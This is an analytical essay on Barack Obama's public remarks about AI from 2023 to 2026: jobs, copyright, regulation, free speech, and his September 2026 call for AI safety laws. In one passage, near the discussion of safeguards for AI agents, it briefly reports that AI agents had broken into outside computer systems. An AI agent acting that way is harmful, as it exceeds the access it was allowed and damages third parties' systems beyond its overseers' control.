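He applied this mainly to jobs. He asked what happens when a language model can do 10 percent of existing jobs better than people can, a hypothetical figure for which he gave no source. He thought AI could already write a legal research memo as well as a second-year associate at a law firm. He said there had been "a little bit of naiveté" during his presidency in the idea that poor people should retrain as coders. That advice fails if AI codes better than all but the best programmers. This is a problem for the 2016 program, which relied heavily on retraining, because workers can't plan a new career without some idea of which jobs will last.

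Obama posed his suggestions mostly as questions. He asked whether society should pay more for nursing, teaching, childcare and art, nearly the same list he had raised with Ito. He also asked whether people should work a shorter week and share jobs, as he had proposed in Milan. A shorter week means less pay unless hourly wages rise, and he didn't say who would cover the difference. Another question was where people would get health care and pensions if more of them worked as independent contractors. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so anyone who leaves a regular job needs another source. Obama's 2010 health care law had created marketplaces for such people, but he didn't discuss whether these would be enough.

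Authors and artists were suing companies for training models on their work without permission, and Patel suggested that these copyright lawsuits could stop AI "in its tracks." Obama replied that he and his wife had sold plenty of books and weren't worried for themselves. He expected creators with legitimate claims to win payment through the courts and regulators. He thought this might slow language models for a while but would be "just a speed bump" in the long run. Patel also asked whether the companies' use of the material was appropriate, and Obama never quite answered. So far, the lawsuits have not stopped the models from improving, as he predicted.

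Patel also asked whether the big AI companies wanted rules to protect their own position. Obama agreed that some suspicion was right, but said he had found "genuine humility" among technology leaders about how powerful the models might be. He also thought they had a commercial interest in avoiding a disaster. Even if he was right on both points, the rules could still keep out smaller competitors, who can less easily afford the testing.

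Other critics thought the order went too far. Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility Toward Emerging Technology* (2023) objected that so much new government oversight could hold back AI's benefits. Obama was not asked about that group, but he answered the general argument when Patel raised it. He said some people had predicted that airbags would kill the car industry, but costs fell and cars got safer. Food and electrical standards likewise help markets because buyers can trust the products. The comparison works best for known dangers that an inspector can test for. Obama acknowledged that AI was different because even the developers weren't sure what their models were doing, and the companies admitted that their tests might be inadequate, so he wanted flexible rules.

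Obama expected others to complain that the order had no teeth, and he answered that it was "just the start" of a process that would unfold over two to five years. Fortune reported that agencies had up to a year to carry out its tasks. Presidents can revoke executive orders, however, and this one was revoked in less than fifteen months.

Obama had the most difficulty with free speech. Patel asked how the government could require a label on one AI-edited picture and not on another without violating the First Amendment. Obama doubted that any blanket rule would work. He said that the law protects people who mock a former president, but that a deepfake of a 13-year-old girl is different, and that courts could work out such distinctions case by case. He left open whether the duty should fall on the user, the toolmaker or the platform.

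Patel then brought up *Red Lion*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to present both sides of public issues. The justification was that the public owns the airwaves, and nothing similar applies to the internet. Obama agreed that regulators would need "a different kind of hook," but argued that public ownership had been a way of saying that broadcasting affects everybody. That is a good reason to want rules, but not the legal basis Patel was asking for, since newspapers also affect everybody and the First Amendment protects their editorial choices.

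Patel mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would generate or edit more and more of what people see in Meta's feeds, and asked Obama whether government should regulate that away. Obama disliked businesses that show people only what they already believe, a model he had called "wildly successful" at Stanford the year before. But he doubted that government could write good rules against it. He hoped customers would get bored and look for something better, as his daughters had with almost every social media app.

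## From job warnings to a call for law, 2025 and 2026

### Three warnings about work

On 3 April 2025, Obama spoke at Hamilton College in Clinton, New York. He spent much of the evening on Donald Trump's pressure on universities and law firms. When Steven Tepper, the college's president, asked how future leaders should approach AI, Obama talked mostly about jobs, according to Rev's transcript, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*.

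Obama expected AI to matter more than the smartphone and to arrive faster, because it can do work in almost every field. His main example was programming, where he said the advanced models already available to companies "can code better than, let's call it 60, 70% of coders." He thought a lot of routine programming would go away, while the best programmers would use the tools to do more. He expected the same in law firms, accounting and other white-collar work, with as much disruption as automation had brought to steel mills and textile plants.

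Some outlets misreported the number. Black Enterprise's *Former President Barack Obama Weighs In On The Human Touch Vs. AI* correctly quotes him as saying that AI codes better than 60 to 70 percent of coders, but then says he claimed it codes 60 to 70 percent better than humans. A LatestLY headline made the same mistake. A model that beats 65 percent of coders may be only slightly better than the best of that group, and it can still be worse than the remaining third of the profession. Obama's own claim was also imprecise. He gave no source, "let's call it" suggests a guess, and the ranking depends on the task, since models in early 2025 were much better at short, self-contained problems than at long projects.

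In 2023 he had called it naive to tell poor people to retrain as coders. Now he told the students that unless they were among the top 1 percent at coding, they were better off with a liberal arts education. He said machines could not yet tell as good a story, show compassion, inspire a child or get a team to believe in a common mission, and he didn't expect them to, so people with those skills would be in more demand than ever. That prediction is a shaky basis for career advice. His own economists made a similar prediction about human skills in 2016, and language models have since undermined part of it. Even if he is right about compassion, jobs that need it often pay badly, as he had pointed out himself.

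Obama thought societies might have to reorganize in five or ten years. Everyone, not just factory workers, could have to work out how to earn enough to feed a family, and people would also need a new source of purpose if work no longer provided one. He called this contentious and offered no policy for it. He also expected deepfakes to get worse, and joked that his image was "usually the lab rat" for them because so much footage of him existed. At Stanford in 2022 he had wanted regulators to inspect the platforms, but at Hamilton he talked about citizens, parents and schools learning to tell true from false.

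In late May, Obama shared articles about a job forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Obama brought the forecast to a much larger audience but did not adopt its numbers as his own.

Obama gave the third warning on 17 June at the Connecticut Forum in Hartford, where the historian Heather Cox Richardson interviewed him at the Bushnell theater, according to CT Mirror. "This AI revolution is not made up, it's not overhyped," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said he had been talking backstage with people from Hartford businesses, and he guaranteed that shifts in white-collar work were coming.

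In Hartford he also explained why he worried more about politics than about the technology. He argued that global trade, inequality and social media had already weakened people's trust in one another, and that AI would add more disruption, faster. He said most big problems persist because people fail to cooperate, even when they know what to do. He gave the example of climate change, where he thought existing technology could cut emissions by 30 percent. The comparison suits the economic side of AI, since governments already know how to tax gains and pay benefits. It is less apt for safety, because developers still lack reliable methods for controlling very capable systems, and cooperation alone won't produce them.

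### Were the warnings right?

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said such warnings were unproven and served an agenda of "Global AI Governance." It was fair to call them unproven in mid-2025, because Amodei had made a forecast, and neither he nor Obama could point to large job losses that AI had clearly caused.

Such losses are hard to identify even when they happen. A company that gives junior work to AI may hire fewer graduates, and people who are never hired aren't counted as layoffs. Weak hiring of office workers is therefore roughly what one would expect early in the process Obama described.

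Weak hiring alone doesn't show that AI is the cause, because companies also hire less when interest rates are high or when they hired too many people a few years earlier. A skeptic could add that if AI were doing the missing employees' work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast.

Even a clear drop in hiring would be far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei forecast, though his forecast runs to 2030.

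The second half of Sacks's charge concerns motive. Obama does favor international rules for AI, as he told Joi Ito in 2016 and would say again in September 2026. But he didn't call for an international AI body at Hamilton or in Hartford. Who wants to use the warning also has no effect on how many office jobs disappear.

### Questions from young leaders

Obama turned from jobs to the control of AI in two conversations with participants in his foundation's leadership programs. The talks took place about a week apart, probably between January and August 2026. The Obama Foundation's account, *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, is undated but was online by late August.

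Oyungoo Enkhbold, who built a free online platform that teaches people in Mongolia and Central Asia about AI, asked how democratic leaders could use the technology while preventing anyone from using it against their citizens. Obama said AI would be even more disruptive than social media. He expected it to speed up cancer research and perhaps give a child in a remote village a personal tutor. He also said it might soon recognize patterns better than some trained radiologists and was already replacing coding jobs in Silicon Valley.

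Obama said that AI is very expensive to develop and that private companies control it, whereas governments had helped pay for earlier technological revolutions, including the internet. He therefore wanted "some public regulatory structure," starting in the United States, to prevent harms such as deepfakes and to steer the technology toward things people need, so that it would benefit more than "a few wealthy corporations."

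Obama's reasoning is plausible, though he left out the step that a government can attach conditions to a technology it funds, and otherwise needs other leverage, such as law. Washington did fund a good deal of basic AI research, so the argument applies mainly to the recent, very expensive models. But Enkhbold had asked about governments that use AI for surveillance, and Obama's answer was about companies. Regulating companies doesn't restrain the government itself. That requires courts and limits on what officials may do with data, which his own administration had examined in 2014.

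At the second talk, Jenny Romano, co-founder of a Portuguese company that helps journalists trace the sources of information, raised responsible use. Obama told her he had not yet seen an effective regulatory framework. He advised people who work on AI to unite across borders around a short list of issues the public would understand: job displacement, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarking.

The second item was new for him. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs or using websites, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads its output. By September, agents had broken into outside computer systems, and Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) lists these cases among the causes of that month's alarm. Obama didn't say what the safeguards should be.

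Watermarking means building a hidden signal into AI-made images, sound or text so that software can recognize it later. In 2023 Obama had left open who should label AI-made pictures. Watermarking partly settles that question, because adding the watermark is the toolmaker's job. But a forger can use a tool that adds no watermark, so a picture without one isn't necessarily real. Romano's company takes the opposite approach, making it possible to verify who said something and when.

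Obama told the group that educating the public was the most important thing to do about AI "right now." People already suspected that AI would affect their jobs and their children's schooling, he said, "but nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way." He also warned the leaders that they lose support when they seem to talk down to people.

### September 2026

Within weeks, AI researchers started the conversation Obama had wanted. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." Other researchers backed him. On Thursday 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI. He said his only concern was that the United States might fail to win, according to Gil's Gizmodo article *Barack Obama* (2026).

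That same Thursday, Obama appeared with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries at a private fundraiser, which Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) places in Manhattan. His office later released a partial transcript. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it." He urged Jeffries, if he became speaker, to have Democrats prepare a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI policy. He also wanted the party's 2028 presidential candidates to make the subject central and bring a clear plan.

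In remarks quoted in the Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he said such a plan should address safety and protect children, and should say concretely where job losses would hit and how the government would respond. Many voters in both parties were angry about a more immediate problem, data centers that took farmland and water and raised electricity bills.

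On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow their work on more capable models so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. This was unusual, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. But their statements were not binding, and any of the three could have changed course later.

Trump answered on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces." He said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins." By Monday he was calling fears about AI a hoax by the radical left.

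Obama published his own statement on X that Monday, 14 September. He called the agreement among the leaders of the frontier labs "a good and necessary first step." He wrote that he was neither an "accelerationist" who expects a techno-utopia nor a "doomer" who thinks AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He argued that choices people were making now would determine whether AI brought medical breakthroughs or a "potential catastrophe," and he didn't want to leave those choices to the industry.

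"Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough," Obama wrote, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of 'Potential Catastrophe' Without Regulation*. He conceded that nobody could "stuff AI back in a box," but argued that people could decide together how companies develop it and how it is used. He asked leaders in Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs, children and spreading the benefits. He also urged the United States to "take the lead" on safety standards for the world, according to a USA Today report excerpted in Welborn's *Hmmm* (2026) on the conservative site HotAir. Welborn commented that AI is precisely what Democrats would want to control.

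Obama also drew attention to Project Blueprint, an effort to bring AI leaders and Democratic lawmakers together on policy. SV Angel, a venture capital firm founded by the Democratic donor Ron Conway, had announced it the same day. Jay Carney, Obama's former White House press secretary, leads it. SV Angel makes its money by investing in technology startups, so it is an odd host for a project that Obama recommended in a post about not leaving decisions to the industry. Lawmakers do need technical advice, though, and much of the expertise is in the companies.

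### What the post left open

Obama asked for concrete proposals but offered none of his own. He didn't name a bill or say whether developers should need a license, whether a regulator could block a dangerous model, or who would test models and against what standard. He welcomed the slowdown without saying how long it should last or whether the government should enforce it. He was vaguer about international standards than in 2016, when he had talked about mutual restraint and verification. This vagueness matters because Trump's main argument against slowing down was China, and Obama called for American leadership but didn't explain why China would follow.

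Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and the Democratic nominee in 2024, also supported a slower pace in a post on the same day. She was more specific, asking Congress to create a federal body for oversight and independent testing. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and wanted a pause in AI development. On 15 September he was due to appear with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, at an event calling for stronger safeguards, so the demand for limits did not strictly follow party lines. Obama's position was closest to Harris's, since both wanted new laws without giving up on the technology.

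Gil wrote that Obama was "trying to have it both ways," but it is consistent to think that AI could turn out very well or very badly. Still, Obama made the middle position easy to take by describing both camps as certain. Coxon had written that people who build AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a claim about risk. Obama ruled out only inevitable doom, and so avoided saying whether he thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent or 30 percent. Someone who thinks it is 1 percent might be content with mandatory testing, while someone who thinks it is 30 percent should probably want something closer to what Sanders wants.

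Sargent (2026) made a different complaint from the left in *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, for The New Republic. He argued that most Democrats had "more or less the right position" on AI, but that their arguments were "way too narrow" to convey the real stakes. Obama's advice at the fundraiser was a list of plans for candidates, which is useful in a campaign but does little to meet this objection. He had come closer to answering it at Hamilton, when he asked how people would share what machines produce and what would give their lives meaning.

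On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the top AI companies agreed to a voluntary "accord" on standards (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, objected the following month. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) argued that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If companies choose what the rules cover, they can leave out whatever would burden them most. Rivals may be willing to report one another's lapses, but they also share an interest in keeping the standards easy to meet. With no law behind the accord, a company that breaks it risks little beyond embarrassment.

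The best argument for the accord is that companies can act on a promise immediately, while Congress might take years to pass a law. Obama had some experience with voluntary agreements, as aides said he had helped make the 2023 testing agreement possible.
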